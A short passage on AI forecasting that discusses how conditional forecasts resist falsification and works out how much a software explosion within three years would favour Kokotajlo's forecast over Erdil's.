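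Some forecasts also contain conditions that could keep them from being proved wrong. Since August the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible. If development pauses for a long time and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast won't have failed. Cotra's time-horizon forecast had no such condition, and it was also the easiest to prove wrong.

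Seeing whether a software explosion happens may settle less than one would expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Kokotajlo about the chance of one within three years. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, put it at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, an explosion would favour his forecast by between 2.5 and 5 to 1, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by less than 2 to 1.
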